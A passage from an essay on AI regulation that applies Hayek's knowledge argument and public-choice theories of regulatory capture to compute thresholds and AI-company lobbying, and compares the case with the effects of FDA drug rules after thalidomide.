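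Cochrane would have governments wait for a "concrete understanding of the problems" before regulating a new technology. The rule that chandsooran calls "Cochrane's Law" is stricter, because it tells governments to wait until they have enough experience to understand the technology's full impact. This rule would still forbid safety laws for steam engines, since nobody fully understands the impact of the industrial revolution even now. Cochrane's test would allow them, because engineers had a concrete understanding of exploding boilers long before historians had a theory of industrial society.

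In *AI*, a Cato Institute podcast interview, Cochrane applied his argument to a letter in which hundreds of economists, researchers and technology executives called for action now to understand AI's economic effects and steer it towards benefiting society. He found it absurd to steer something while admitting that one does not know what it will do. This objection does not apply to their call for more research, which he dismissed because economists were already writing a great many papers about AI.

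### How rules age

Even a sensible rule can become a bad one when the technology changes. In *Regulating AI*, Pethokoukis and Howell (2024) discuss the old requirement that a man walk in front of a motor vehicle with a red flag. Britain introduced it in 1865 for steam engines on roads, twenty years before Karl Benz built his first car, and kept light cars under the old restrictions until 1896. Bronwyn Howell, of the American Enterprise Institute, says the rule reflected fears of runaway horses, although a car was easier to control than a horse. Pedestrians also learned to watch the flag, so they were unprepared for cars without one.

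Dickinson's main example is the American Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Congress passed it in 1986 to deal with skilled criminals who broke into computers, mainly those of the government and banks. The law made it a crime to enter such a computer without authorization or to "exceed authorized access". In the 1990s, Congress extended the law to almost any computer connected to the internet and allowed private parties to sue under it.

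By then computers were on most office desks, and employers had rules for using them. A worker who checked personal email against company policy had arguably exceeded "authorized access" and broken a federal law meant for hackers. Companies used the Act in ordinary business disputes, and prosecutors could choose among a huge number of possible offenders. The appeals courts disagreed about what the phrase meant until the Supreme Court decided *Van Buren v. United States* in 2021. In that case, a police officer had searched a licence plate database for personal reasons. The Court held, six to three, that he had not exceeded his access, because he was entitled to obtain the information, even though he misused it.

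Dickinson thinks agencies would have similar trouble keeping AI rules up to date. They must analyse the costs of a new rule, consult the public and prepare for lawsuits, so they often put off changing an old one or issue informal guidance instead. He therefore prefers broad standards, such as a duty to act reasonably, to precise rules. Standards are easier for a legislature to write, and judges can fit them to new facts, but people find it harder to know what they require. In the 1990s, for example, Montana replaced its numerical daytime speed limit with a requirement to drive at a "reasonable and prudent" speed, and the state's highest court struck the law down as too vague.

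His computer-crime example partly undermines this preference. "Exceed authorized access" was a vague phrase, and the courts, which he trusts more than legislatures, took decades to settle its meaning. He also mentions the Copyright Act of 1976, which shows that broad wording can become outdated too. Congress tried to make the Act neutral between technologies, but disputes over home video recorders soon followed. In both cases, a duty to review the law every few years might have helped more than choosing between rules and standards.

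### Compute thresholds

Some AI laws set a threshold for the amount of computation used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Its developer must then test it for serious dangers and report serious incidents. In October 2023 President Biden ordered American developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

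Programmers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. If the amount needed falls threefold each year, then after three years a model trained with 10²⁵ / 3³, or about 3.7 × 10²³ operations, will match an older one trained at the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. The law would presume the older model risky and leave the newer one alone, although they could do the same things.

The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for a language model to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. The estimate ranged from five to fourteen months, a difference that becomes large over three years.

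| Halving time | Fall per year | Operations needed after three years to match a 10²⁵ model |
|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.8-fold | 1.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 8 months | 2.8-fold | 4.4 × 10²³ |
| 5 months | 5.3-fold | 6.8 × 10²² |

Epoch AI used models released up to 2023, and newer methods may have changed the pace. If the figure fell tenfold each year, it would be 10²² after three years.

The Chinese company DeepSeek soon provided a real example with its V3 model, released in December 2024. V3 used 37 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens (fragments of text). Researchers usually estimate training computation at six operations per parameter per token, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for V3, a third of the EU's threshold. Yet V3 did better than the original GPT-4 of 2023 on most standard tests, and outside researchers believe GPT-4 took about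 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train.

The threshold also covers more and more models that are no longer exceptional. GPT-4 was probably the first model above 10²⁵, and Epoch AI counted more than thirty by the middle of 2025. The EU had not changed the threshold when developers' duties took effect that August. However, the Act allows the European Commission to change it or to designate a dangerous model below it, and the developer of a model above it can argue that the model is harmless.

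The American threshold did not last as long. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, a month before xAI released Grok 3, probably the first model above 10²⁶. Later that year, California passed a law that uses the same number and requires officials to review the definition every year.

Frequent revision would not remove the difficulty, because officials would still have to decide what the threshold should track. If they were worried about one fixed ability, such as helping to design a pathogen, they would have to keep lowering it. DeepSeek put the cost of V3's final training run at about $5.6 million. At the same price, 3.7 × 10²³ operations would cost roughly $630,000, which many universities and small companies could afford. If officials instead raised the threshold to keep up with the most powerful models, they would regulate only a few rich firms and miss any model that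 could do what the best ones did three years earlier. Some critics would therefore regulate companies rather than individual models.

Hayek's warning about favouring what can be measured applies here, since a regulator may choose computation because it is easy to count. But that is also a good practical reason to use it, because a company knows roughly how much computation it will use before training begins, whereas nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. Using the number only to decide which companies to question first does little harm, but using it to decide which models may be sold is much riskier.

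### Who has the knowledge?

A few companies hold the most important information about the hazards of frontier AI, such as safety test results and records of security failures, and a disclosure law can require them to provide it. Hayek's argument gives little reason to think this impossible, because his planner had to collect facts from millions of people.

Other relevant facts are still dispersed. A company's report to a regulator will not show how much time a model saves plumbers or clinics, and they may not know themselves until they try it. Officials could therefore learn a good deal about a model's dangers and still badly underestimate what people would lose if it were restricted.

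Companies do not fully know what their technology will do either. Howell points out that AI models can have abilities nobody expected, and that the developer of an open model does not control what others later do with it. She concludes that early restrictions may stop useful products or guard against the wrong harms. She also trusts developers to test their models, because they have nothing to gain from releasing something harmful, and cites a Stanford count of only 123 harmful incidents in 2023.

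Her two arguments fit together badly. If developers do not know what a model can do, good intentions will not reliably stop them from releasing a dangerous one. The incident count covers reported harms from models already in use, so it is very weak evidence about the risk of a rare disaster from a stronger model. But the companies' ignorance is also a problem for disclosure, since they cannot disclose what they do not know. A government may have to require new tests and decide which ones are worth their cost. Howell fears that models passing these tests would give the public a false sense of safety.

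### Acemoglu's use of Hayek

The economist Daron Acemoglu thinks Hayek's case for dispersed decisions may now be a reason to regulate. In a 2023 article for Project Syndicate, he argues that AI could not make central planning work, because much of the knowledge Hayek had in mind never becomes data and a planner with better data might abuse it. Stalin, he argues, had enough information during the Ukrainian famine of the early 1930s and used it to extract as much grain as possible.

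Acemoglu was more worried about companies. He argued that if a large share of humanity gets its information from the same model, a private firm will have centralised knowledge without state planning. He named Google and Microsoft as the firms leading this development, and concluded that governments might have to regulate to keep decisions decentralised.

Hayek partly anticipated this. In 1945 he equated planning by organised industries with monopoly, and in *The Road to Serfdom* he feared it would leave consumers at the monopolists' mercy. But he denied that technology made monopoly inevitable, and observed that would-be monopolists regularly sought and often got help from the state.

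In his essay, Cochrane replies to another passage by Acemoglu, which The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI, Society, and Democracy* reproduces. Acemoglu wrote that society is so complex that disrupting it can have all kinds of unforeseen consequences, and that entrepreneurs should not be left to safeguard its institutions. Cochrane accepts the first point but thinks it supports the opposite conclusion, since officials cannot manage consequences that nobody can foresee. He would rely on competition instead. His reply works better against a plan for managing the whole of society than against Acemoglu's fear of monopoly, because a monopoly lacks competition.

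The market has become more competitive than Acemoglu expected in 2023. Anthropic, Meta and several Chinese companies have released strong models, and anyone can download the weights of some of them. But only a few companies can afford to train the most capable models, so his worry still applies. Policies that help new firms enter the market, which Hayek called "planning for competition", would best address it. Requiring a licence for every powerful model could have the opposite effect if only the largest companies could afford one.

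## Who gains from regulation?

If only the largest AI companies could afford a licence, they would have a reason to ask governments to require one. Public-choice economists suspect that motives like this lie behind much regulation. Their argument would apply even to a fully informed government, because they question whose interests it would serve.

### Why shoppers don't lobby

Suppose a government restricts sugar imports. A hundred million shoppers each pay $1 a year more for sugar, and five sugar companies each earn an extra $20 million. Few shoppers will spend an afternoon fighting the restriction to save a dollar, but every company will hire a lobbyist to defend it. Because the gains are concentrated and the costs are diffuse, the restriction may survive even though it makes almost everyone in the country worse off.

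The shoppers might not act together even if they lost more. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that people who share an interest will not necessarily act on it. If a tariff raises the price of wheat, every wheat farmer gets the higher price, including those who never paid dues to the farmers' lobby. One farmer's dues are unlikely to decide whether the tariff passes, so a self-interested farmer keeps the money and hopes the others pay.

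Small groups can organise more easily than large ones. Olson explains why in an encyclopedia entry, *collective action* (2008). If an industry has two equal firms, each gets half of whatever its own lobbying wins, and the two can bargain over how to split the cost. With ten firms, each gets a tenth, and in a group of a million, each member gets a millionth. Nobody bargains in a group that large because nobody notices whether one member has paid. Large groups usually organise only if they can reward members who contribute or punish those who don't, as a union does when it makes membership a condition of the job.

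Olson adds that people who want to enter a protected trade almost never have such rewards to offer. This is a particular problem with a new technology, because the firm that a rule would keep out may not exist yet and so can't argue against the rule at a hearing.

The theory does less well with environmental groups. Millions of people pay to join them, although they would breathe the cleaner air anyway.

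### What an industry wants from the state

George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, used Olson's reasoning to explain regulation. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), he argued that an industry usually acquires its regulation, which "is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". He thought an industry might seek four favours from the state: cash, control over the entry of rivals, action against substitutes (butter producers want less margarine), and help in fixing prices.

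Stigler thought a powerful industry would usually prefer control over entry to its market to a cash subsidy, even though cash seems the most convenient form of help. Quotas on imported oil were then costing Americans at least $5 billion a year, and he estimated that only $2.5 billion in cash would have pleased the refiners as much. But they would have had to share a subsidy with every new company that opened a refinery.

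His examples of entry control come from airlines and trucking. The Civil Aeronautics Board had not let one new major airline start since its creation in 1938. Truckers were filing more than 5,000 applications a year for new interstate certificates, yet the number of licensed carriers fell from about 21,000 in 1944 to under 16,000 in 1959. In the early 1930s Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck to carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the trains.

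Stigler argued that voters put up with this because they choose representatives, not individual policies. A politician who refuses favours to ten industries makes ten well-funded enemies and gets little thanks from the people who save a few dollars from each refusal.

Stigler's statistics are weaker than his examples. He compared truck weight limits across 48 states and found them looser where farmers owned many trucks and where railways mostly carried long-distance freight, which trucks could not do as well. But the limits were also looser where the roads were better, as one would expect if states were only trying to protect their roads. He also tested whether 11 occupations obtained licensing earlier in states where the occupation was larger or more urban. More than half of the results were not statistically significant, and he admitted that they were "not robust".

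Economists now associate the article with regulatory capture, in which a regulatory regime comes to serve the interests of the firms it regulates. Stigler never used the phrase in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*. An otherwise respectful critique in ProMarket lists overclaiming as the article's most obvious weakness.

### Peltzman gives consumers some votes

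Stigler had been slow to accept that regulation had much effect. Sam Peltzman, then his doctoral student, found in the 1960s that federal deposit insurance had greatly reduced the number of new banks. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) quotes Peltzman's recollection of Stigler's response: "Come back in another 6 months with the right answer." Peltzman never found a different answer, and Stigler's 1971 article reports that the insurance rules had cut entry into banking by 60 per cent.

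Peltzman amended the theory in 1976. In his model a politician sets the price of a product to win as much support as possible from both producers and consumers. Suppose a product costs $10 to make, and customers buy 30 − p million units at a price of p dollars. A monopolist would charge $20 and earn $100 million. Profit would be $99 million at $19, $96 million at $18 and $91 million at $17.

Suppose each $1 million of industry profit wins the politician 1,000 votes through campaign spending, and each extra dollar on the price loses 4,000. Cutting the price from the monopoly level of $20 to $19 reduces profit by $1 million, so it loses 1,000 votes and gains 4,000. The next $1 cut loses 3,000 and gains 4,000. A further cut to $17 would lose 5,000 and gain only 4,000, so the politician stops at $18. The industry gets most of what it wants but never all of it, because a small cut below the monopoly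 price reduces profit only slightly and so loses few votes. If a consumer group made shoppers angrier, so that each extra dollar lost 10,000 votes, the price would fall to $15.

Producers in a competitive industry selling at $10 have a lot to gain from a politician who would set the price at $18. Customers of a monopoly that charges more than $18 also gain. If the market price is already near $18, neither side has much reason to lobby.

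Peltzman later moved further from Stigler. The environmental and worker-safety laws of the 1970s applied to many industries at once, and those industries resisted them. Airlines and trucking firms had apparently captured their regulators, yet Congress deregulated both over strong objections from inside the industries. By 2022 Peltzman thought industries often oppose a new regulation but influence how it works once they are subject to it. If so, a company that opposes a bill may still have considerable influence over the agency the bill creates.

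### The cost of competing for favours

Rent-seeking means spending resources to win favours from government instead of producing something of value. Gordon Tullock, a founder of public choice theory, pointed out that it can waste a great deal even when the favour only transfers money from some people to others. A lawyer who spends a year arguing over who gets an import quota could have spent that year on something useful.

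In 1980 Tullock described the competition as a kind of lottery. Several rivals want a prize worth V, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. If a rival spends x while the others spend Y between them, its expected profit is:

V × x / (x + Y) − x

The rival keeps spending until another dollar adds exactly one dollar to its expected winnings, which happens when V × Y / (x + Y)² = 1. With n equal rivals, Y is (n − 1)x and total spending is nx. Each therefore spends (n − 1)V/n², and together they spend (n − 1)V/n.

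For a favour worth $100 million, the results are:

| Rivals | Each spends | All spend | Each one's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $25 million | $50 million | $25 million |
| 10 | $9 million | $90 million | $1 million |

Ten rivals together spend nearly the whole value of the favour on the fight. Real companies seem to spend much less on lobbying than this formula suggests, a puzzle that economists have discussed for decades. Olson's free riders may partly explain it. In Tullock's model, the winner keeps the whole prize, but a law that suits one AI company will often suit its competitors too, so each has some reason to let the others pay. The formula also applies to fights over blocking a law, since avoiding $100 million in costs is worth as much to a company as receiving $100 million.

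### Bootleggers and Baptists

Bruce Yandle, an economist who had reviewed regulations in the US federal government, argued in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) that the most successful campaigns for regulation combine a moral cause with a group that will profit. In the American South, Baptists campaigned for laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, benefited because the same laws closed their legal competitors. The moral cause helps politicians because they can't easily defend a favour by saying that a company wanted it.

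Yandle joined the government in 1976 expecting to teach regulators some economics. He found that many already knew plenty, and some people in industry were afraid he would succeed in removing costly rules. He concluded that regulators were minimising their own burdens, including the consequences of making a mistake. Trying to avoid mistakes may also make them slow. Simple, uniform rules suited them. Petrochemical plants, for example, had to cut emissions by the same percentage at every stack, although a target for the whole plant would have reduced pollution as much for less money.

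The theory helps to explain why a rule passes and what form it takes, but it can't show that the rule is bad. Bootleggers' profits did not make the Baptists wrong about drink, and a company that sells seat belts will support a seat-belt law that saves lives. A sceptic still has to show that a rule does more harm than good.

### How a safety rule can shut out rivals

Suppose a law requires every AI developer to keep safety records, pay for an audit and employ lawyers to deal with a new agency, which costs $5 million a year whatever the developer's size. That is 0.01 per cent of a large company's $50 billion revenue but 25 per cent of a start-up's $20 million, and the start-up may have to close. The large company can dislike the law and still gain from it if the start-up would have taken more than $5 million of its business.

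Peltzman saw that even rules with real benefits can favour established companies over small ones. Established drug companies can bear the cost of proving that a medicine is safe and effective far more easily than small ones. Conversable Economist reports that many small American banks disappeared under the heavy requirements of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010.

A legislature can reduce the problem by exempting small firms. If the law applied only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, it would cost none of them more than 1 per cent of revenue. Politicians often have good reason to favour small businesses, whose many owners and employees vote. In Stigler's own figures, the smallest oil refineries received import quotas equal to 11.4 per cent of the oil they used, while the largest received only 3.8 per cent.

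The barrier also matters less where entry is already extremely expensive. Compliance costs of $5 million would add 0.5 per cent to the cost of a $1 billion training run. They would matter much more to a university or a small company that adapts an existing model, so a sceptic needs to ask whether the law covers such organisations. Waiting for a licence may also bankrupt a start-up with six months' cash, even if the application is free.

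### Altman's request for a licence

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Senate committee that the government should set up an agency to license powerful AI systems and withdraw the licence from any developer that broke safety standards. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, also supported licensing and compared it to having to prove that one can drive.

In Reason's *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism*, Yandle applied his own theory to Altman, casting him as a Baptist and possibly a bootlegger too. Altman's concern about safety might be altruistic ("who can know?"), but OpenAI would help to write the standards for everyone else and could keep its early lead. Yandle also feared that "sandboxes", in which companies try out new products alongside regulators, could let competitors learn one another's plans and begin to behave like a cartel.

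The charge is plausible, but Altman had also told the senators that new rules should not burden small companies and open-source projects. Congress did not create the agency, and two years later he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". It is odd that he gave up on licences if they were such a good way to protect OpenAI. He may have made the request sincerely and then changed his mind, or licensing may have looked profitable while OpenAI was far ahead and less so once others had caught up. Both speeches can be explained by the bootlegger theory, so they are poor evidence for it.

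The R Street Institute argues more generally from competition in the AI market. It says that five or six companies have taken turns leading the market, with about ten more close behind, and that quality-adjusted prices have fallen by about 80 per cent since 2023. Leading companies under such pressure might well want the state to restrain their rivals, and public fear of AI gives them a respectable reason to ask. Another article from the institute, *The political economy of artificial intelligence*, describes the likely result as "guardrails that double as moats". But competition shows only that companies have a motive to seek such rules, and it gives them an equally good motive to oppose any rule that would slow them down.

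In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture by frightening people. Anthropic had supported a California law whose strictest duties fall only on developers with more than $500 million in revenue, including Anthropic. Such a law does little to keep out start-ups. It could still hurt large rivals that had been spending less on safety, so the exemption for smaller developers doesn't settle whether Sacks was right.

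### What researchers have found about AI companies

Academic studies of AI lobbying give more attention to companies that want weaker rules. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. The experts were congressional staff, academics and members of think tanks and advocacy groups, and most were American. The researchers did not contact anyone then working for a company that developed general-purpose AI. They defined capture as a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence, and showed the experts a list of ways companies might exert that influence.

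Experts in 15 of the interviews considered agenda-setting important. Companies set the agenda when they persuade officials to think about AI mainly as a race with China, for example, or to consider some harms but not others. Experts in 13 interviews cited direct advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, and experts in 10 cited influence over academic research.

Most of the experts worried that capture would lead to weak regulation or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation to restrict competition, and two of those were doubtful. One thought the idea made no sense in an industry where a training run can cost a billion dollars, because the expense already keeps most rivals out. But another said large companies might want to turn their existing practices into law so that competitors had to match them, which is close to what Yandle feared.

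Seventeen interviews can show what informed people suspected in early 2024, but not how often it happened. The sample was not random, and company lobbyists might have answered differently. Most of the experts did not think that industry had already captured American AI policy. They also named 14 different goals for regulation, from preventing harm to encouraging innovation, so they could easily have disagreed about whether industry had captured a particular law.

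In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues listed 27 "mechanisms" of capture and looked for them in 100 news articles. Researchers had collected 25 of the articles in a private forum, and the other 75 were Reuters stories from around the time of three international AI summits. The team found 249 instances. The most common argument for lighter treatment, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 per cent of the articles. Complaints about red tape came next, at 15 per cent.

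The choice of articles affected the results considerably. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the forum articles but only 3 per cent of the Reuters stories. Two people read each article separately. At first they agreed completely on just 21 of the 100 articles and identified no mechanism in common on 35, but they settled their differences by discussion. Birhane and colleagues say they can't show whether any of the tactics changed a law, though they urge policymakers to treat capture as an emergency.

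Their definition of capture is also very broad. It includes exaggerating what AI can do and breaking existing laws, which may be serious misconduct but is different from controlling the regulator. A company that says regulation stifles innovation may be repeating a lobbyist's line, but it may also be right, and Hayek would have said much the same without a financial motive.

### Where the money went

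Lobbying figures avoid some of these problems of judgement. In the United States, the number of lobbyists working on AI rose by 120 per cent between 2022 and 2023, and industry hired 85 per cent of them, according to figures that Wei and colleagues cite. In 2023, 77 per cent of the registered meetings that senior European Commission officials held about AI were with industry.

AI companies have since spent more on lobbying. OpenAI reported spending $260,000 on federal lobbying in 2023 and about $3 million in 2025. Anthropic also spent about $3 million in 2025, and Meta about $26 million. These totals cover every subject the companies lobbied on, including taxes and copyright.

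Election spending is much larger. Leading the Future raised $125 million in 2025 to support candidates who want one light national framework instead of separate state laws. It is a super PAC, a political fund that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety bill. Meta set up its own political funds to support candidates friendly to the industry.

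In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. Sacks would presumably say that Anthropic was backing rules it expected to profit from. But most of the known political spending by AI companies and their investors before the 2026 midterms favoured fewer or lighter rules.

Some political gifts are harder to classify. Birhane and colleagues list the $250 million that Elon Musk gave to groups supporting Donald Trump in 2024. Musk had many interests besides AI, and that August he publicly supported a California safety bill that OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed.

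### Capture can also stop a rule

Supporters of regulation reply that if companies can secure rules that help them, they can also block rules that would hurt them. Olson's argument applies here too. A handful of AI developers would bear the cost of a safety law, while its benefits would be spread over millions of people, each of whom may gain only a slightly smaller chance of being hurt. The developers will therefore organise, while the public mostly won't. On this reasoning, the same imbalance that gives a country too many sugar quotas could also leave it with too little safety regulation.

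A sceptic can answer that inaction at least leaves the market open to a new company that may offer something better. This is a good argument against a quota that raises prices, but it is less convincing where the harm falls on people who are not customers, because competition gives a company little reason to protect them.

Diffuse groups sometimes win. The political scientist James Q. Wilson argued in 1980 that a determined politician or campaigner can mobilise the public against a concentrated industry, often after a scandal or disaster. Wilson's account fits the environmental laws of the 1970s, while Stigler's theory does not. But laws passed this way may come late, and Peltzman's later view suggests that the industry will keep lobbying after the public loses interest.

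Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), distinguish strong from weak regulatory capture. Under strong capture, industry influence is so harmful that the public would be better off with no regulation. Under weak capture, industry influence makes regulation worse, but the public still benefits from the regulation. If a drug agency approves one dubious medicine after meeting the manufacturer but keeps ten dangerous ones off the market, abolishing the agency would probably be a mistake. Sceptics often treat any evidence of capture as evidence of strong capture.

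### How to tell which kind of capture has happened

Carpenter also set a demanding standard of proof. Someone who alleges capture should say what the public interest required, show that policy moved away from it towards what the industry wanted, and show that the industry intended this shift and did enough to cause it. Evidence that the industry lobbied on a law satisfies only part of the last condition. He used the term "corrosive capture" for cases in which an industry weakens regulation rather than using it to keep out competitors.

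These cases should leave different traces:

| Evidence | Capture that protects leading firms | Capture that weakens or blocks rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who lobbied | Large firms support the rule and small rivals oppose it | Large and small firms oppose it together |
| Changes to the text | Duties come to match what the leaders already do | Exemptions grow and duties become voluntary |
| Share prices when the rule passes | Leaders rise and challengers fall | The whole industry falls |
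| Later years | Fewer firms enter and prices rise | Inspections and fines decline while harm continues |

Companies' private positions are better evidence of what they want than their speeches. Wei and colleagues cite reports that many companies supporting AI regulation in public were much less supportive in private. They also describe efforts to widen the open-source exemption in the EU's AI Act and to raise its computing threshold so that it covered fewer models. Both examples belong in the right-hand column.

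The same lobbying can be hard to classify, though. Cédric O, a former French minister who helped to found the AI company Mistral, lobbied for a provision that would have exempted the company from some of the Act's requirements. Someone worried about safety would see a former official helping a company to escape regulation. But Mistral was also a small challenger to American companies, so Stigler might have seen a new entrant trying to remove a barrier.

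Evidence about prices and entry will take years to collect, and a fall in the number of new AI companies could result from the cost of chips as easily as from a law. Researchers could separate these causes by comparing companies just above and just below a legal threshold, if there are enough of them.

Carpenter, Moss and their contributors thought that governments could limit capture without abandoning regulation. For example, independent reviewers can check an agency's rules, and a public advocate can argue for consumers who would otherwise be unrepresented. For AI, Wei and colleagues recommend more technical staff in government, other funding for academic research, and stricter limits on officials leaving to work for companies they oversaw. They would also protect the independence of private auditors, whom industry can capture too. Most of their experts doubted that disclosing lobbying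 would be enough.

One drawback of these measures is that an agency may have trouble hiring good engineers if it bans them from joining AI companies for two years after they leave. Stigler would also have asked who was going to vote for the reforms. He thought it as pointless to criticise the railways' regulator for favouring railways as to criticise a grocery chain for selling groceries, since the commissioners were responding to whoever supported them. Reformers would need to change who supports the regulator. They could also limit the agency's powers, since a lobbyist gains much less from influencing an agency that can only inspect test results than from influencing one that decides which companies may operate.

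## Have regulators of earlier technologies been too cautious?

Even an agency that no lobbyist has influenced can make two kinds of mistake: it can let through a harmful product (a false approval), or block or delay a beneficial one (a false rejection). Sceptics argue that officials worry far more about false approvals, because people can see the victims. If an agency approves a heart drug that kills 500 patients, reporters will find the families and a committee will question the officials responsible, but if it delays a drug that would have saved 500, nobody can identify the patients who died because of the delay.

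### A rule for weighing the two errors

Suppose there is a chance q that a new product is harmful. If it is harmless it brings a benefit B, and if it is harmful it does harm H. On average, society gains from approving it when:

(1 − q)B > qH

An official who gives visible harm k times its real weight approves it only when:

(1 − q)B > kqH

If B and H are equal, society should approve any product with less than a 50 per cent chance of being harmful. With k = 4, the official approves it only if the chance is below 20 per cent. If a product has a 30 per cent chance of being harmful, and B and H are both $100 million, approving it would bring an average gain of $40 million ($70 million minus $30 million), but the official would turn it down.

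Officials can also be too permissive. If a product's benefits are obvious and its harm is slow and hard to trace, k may be less than one. At k = 0.25, the official would accept a chance of harm of up to 80 per cent. Regulatory capture could also lower k. The rule therefore supports the sceptics only where people notice the harm a product does more easily than the harm of going without it.

Real officials can also ask for more tests. This makes them less likely to approve a bad product, but if the product is good, everyone who needs it has to wait.

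### Thalidomide and the 1962 drug law

Thalidomide was a sedative that went on sale in West Germany in 1957 and later in dozens of other countries. Doctors gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness, and about 10,000 babies were born with deformed limbs or other damage. It never went on sale in the United States, because Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), thought the manufacturer had not tested it properly.

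American law still allowed companies to hand out unapproved drugs for research. Seidman reports in *The Politics of Policy Analysis* (1977) that 1,200 American doctors received more than 2.5 million thalidomide tablets and gave them to about 20,000 patients, of whom 624 were reportedly pregnant. Ten deformed babies were born to women who had taken these tablets early in pregnancy. The doctors had no legal duty to tell patients that the drug was experimental.

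Congress responded to thalidomide in 1962 with a new drug law. Until then, a manufacturer had to show only that a drug was safe, and could start selling it if the FDA did not object in time, usually within 60 days. The law ended this automatic approval and gave the FDA control over tests on people. It also required companies to prove that their drugs worked, which had little to do with thalidomide, an effective sedative. Parke-Davis submitted 430 pages to the FDA for a drug it marketed in 1958, and about 72,000 for an anaesthetic in 1968.

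Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, tried to measure what patients had gained and lost from the 1962 drug law. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 drugs with new active ingredients a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To estimate what would have happened without the law, Peltzman used pre-1962 data to fit a model that predicted the number of new drugs from prescriptions sold, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already available. The model forecast about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, so he attributed the whole fall to the law.

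He then valued the missing drugs by their consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers are willing to pay and what they actually pay. The new drugs introduced in one year brought a lifetime surplus of $491 million before the law and $82 million after it. He concluded that the law was costing patients roughly $400 million a year, or $330 million if a drug's benefits lasted only 15 years. That loss was comparable to a tax of 5 to 10 per cent on prescriptions.

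The law did save patients some money they would have wasted on useless drugs. Using the American Medical Association's evaluations and deliberately pessimistic assumptions, Peltzman estimated that patients wasted $17.3 million a year on each year's new drugs before the law and $3.4 million after it. Even if this waste had continued for ever, the saving would have been worth about $139 million, well below the loss.

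Sales may be a poor guide to a drug's value, since doctors choose drugs that they neither pay for nor take, and advertising may mislead them. Peltzman's best answer was to check which drugs two states' welfare programmes would pay for. If the law had removed mostly useless drugs, the states' experts should have accepted a larger share of the drugs introduced after it than of those introduced before. Instead, the share fell from 31 to 27 per cent in Illinois and from 43 to 29 per cent in California.

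His claim that the law caused the whole fall is weaker. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (1978), point out that his model included only the demand for drugs, so he attributed the effects of anything else that changed after 1962 to the law. Chemists may have been running out of easy discoveries. The thalidomide disaster probably made doctors and companies more careful regardless of the law, and safety tests were becoming more thorough and expensive.

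The study compared the United States with Britain, where companies worked with the same science and had lived through the same disaster under lighter regulation. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. This suggests that the American law roughly doubled the cost of a new drug, and the study's fuller models put the increase at 1.8 to 2.3 times. The study deliberately attributed the whole British decline to causes other than regulation. Britain had also begun to review the safety of new drugs, so the true effect of regulation may have been larger.

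Neither study accounts for the disasters that the law may have prevented. Peltzman tried to do so in a longer work by comparing occasional disasters like thalidomide with delays to important cures, but nobody knew how many of either to expect, and Seidman calls the analysis "highly speculative". There is therefore good evidence that the law made new drugs scarcer and more expensive to develop, but much weaker evidence that Americans would have been better off without it.

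### Too strict for some diseases and too lax for others

A regulator can be too cautious about one drug and not cautious enough about another. In a standard clinical trial, an ineffective drug has a 2.5 per cent chance of passing by luck. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, asked what chance would minimise the total expected harm to patients. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) published the analysis in the *Journal of Econometrics*.

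The study used American data on death and disability to score the severity of each disease from 0 (no loss of health) to 1 (death). It counted the harm of rejecting a drug that works as the severity score of the patient's disease, and the harm of approving a drug that does not work as 0.07, the average severity of the side effects of medical treatment. By this measure, a false rejection is about ten times as bad as a false approval for pancreatic cancer, but slightly less bad for prostate cancer.

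| Disease | Severity | Best chance of passing an ineffective drug |
|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 5.1% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% |

Montazerhodjat and Lo found the usual 2.5 per cent standard too strict for 20 of the 25 diseases they studied and too lax for the other five, which included diabetes and breast cancer. The FDA has special programmes that speed up drugs for serious diseases, but Montazerhodjat and Lo found no sign in its published descriptions of these programmes that it relaxes the standard for such drugs.

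The figures depend heavily on the assumption that half of all drugs entering these trials work. If so, about 22 per cent of the drugs approved for pancreatic cancer under the looser standard would be useless. If only one drug in ten worked, the figure would be 72 per cent, and the best standard would be stricter. The analysis also treats side effects as the same for every disease, although cancer drugs are often unusually toxic. But neither objection justifies applying a single standard to all diseases.

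### What caution has cost

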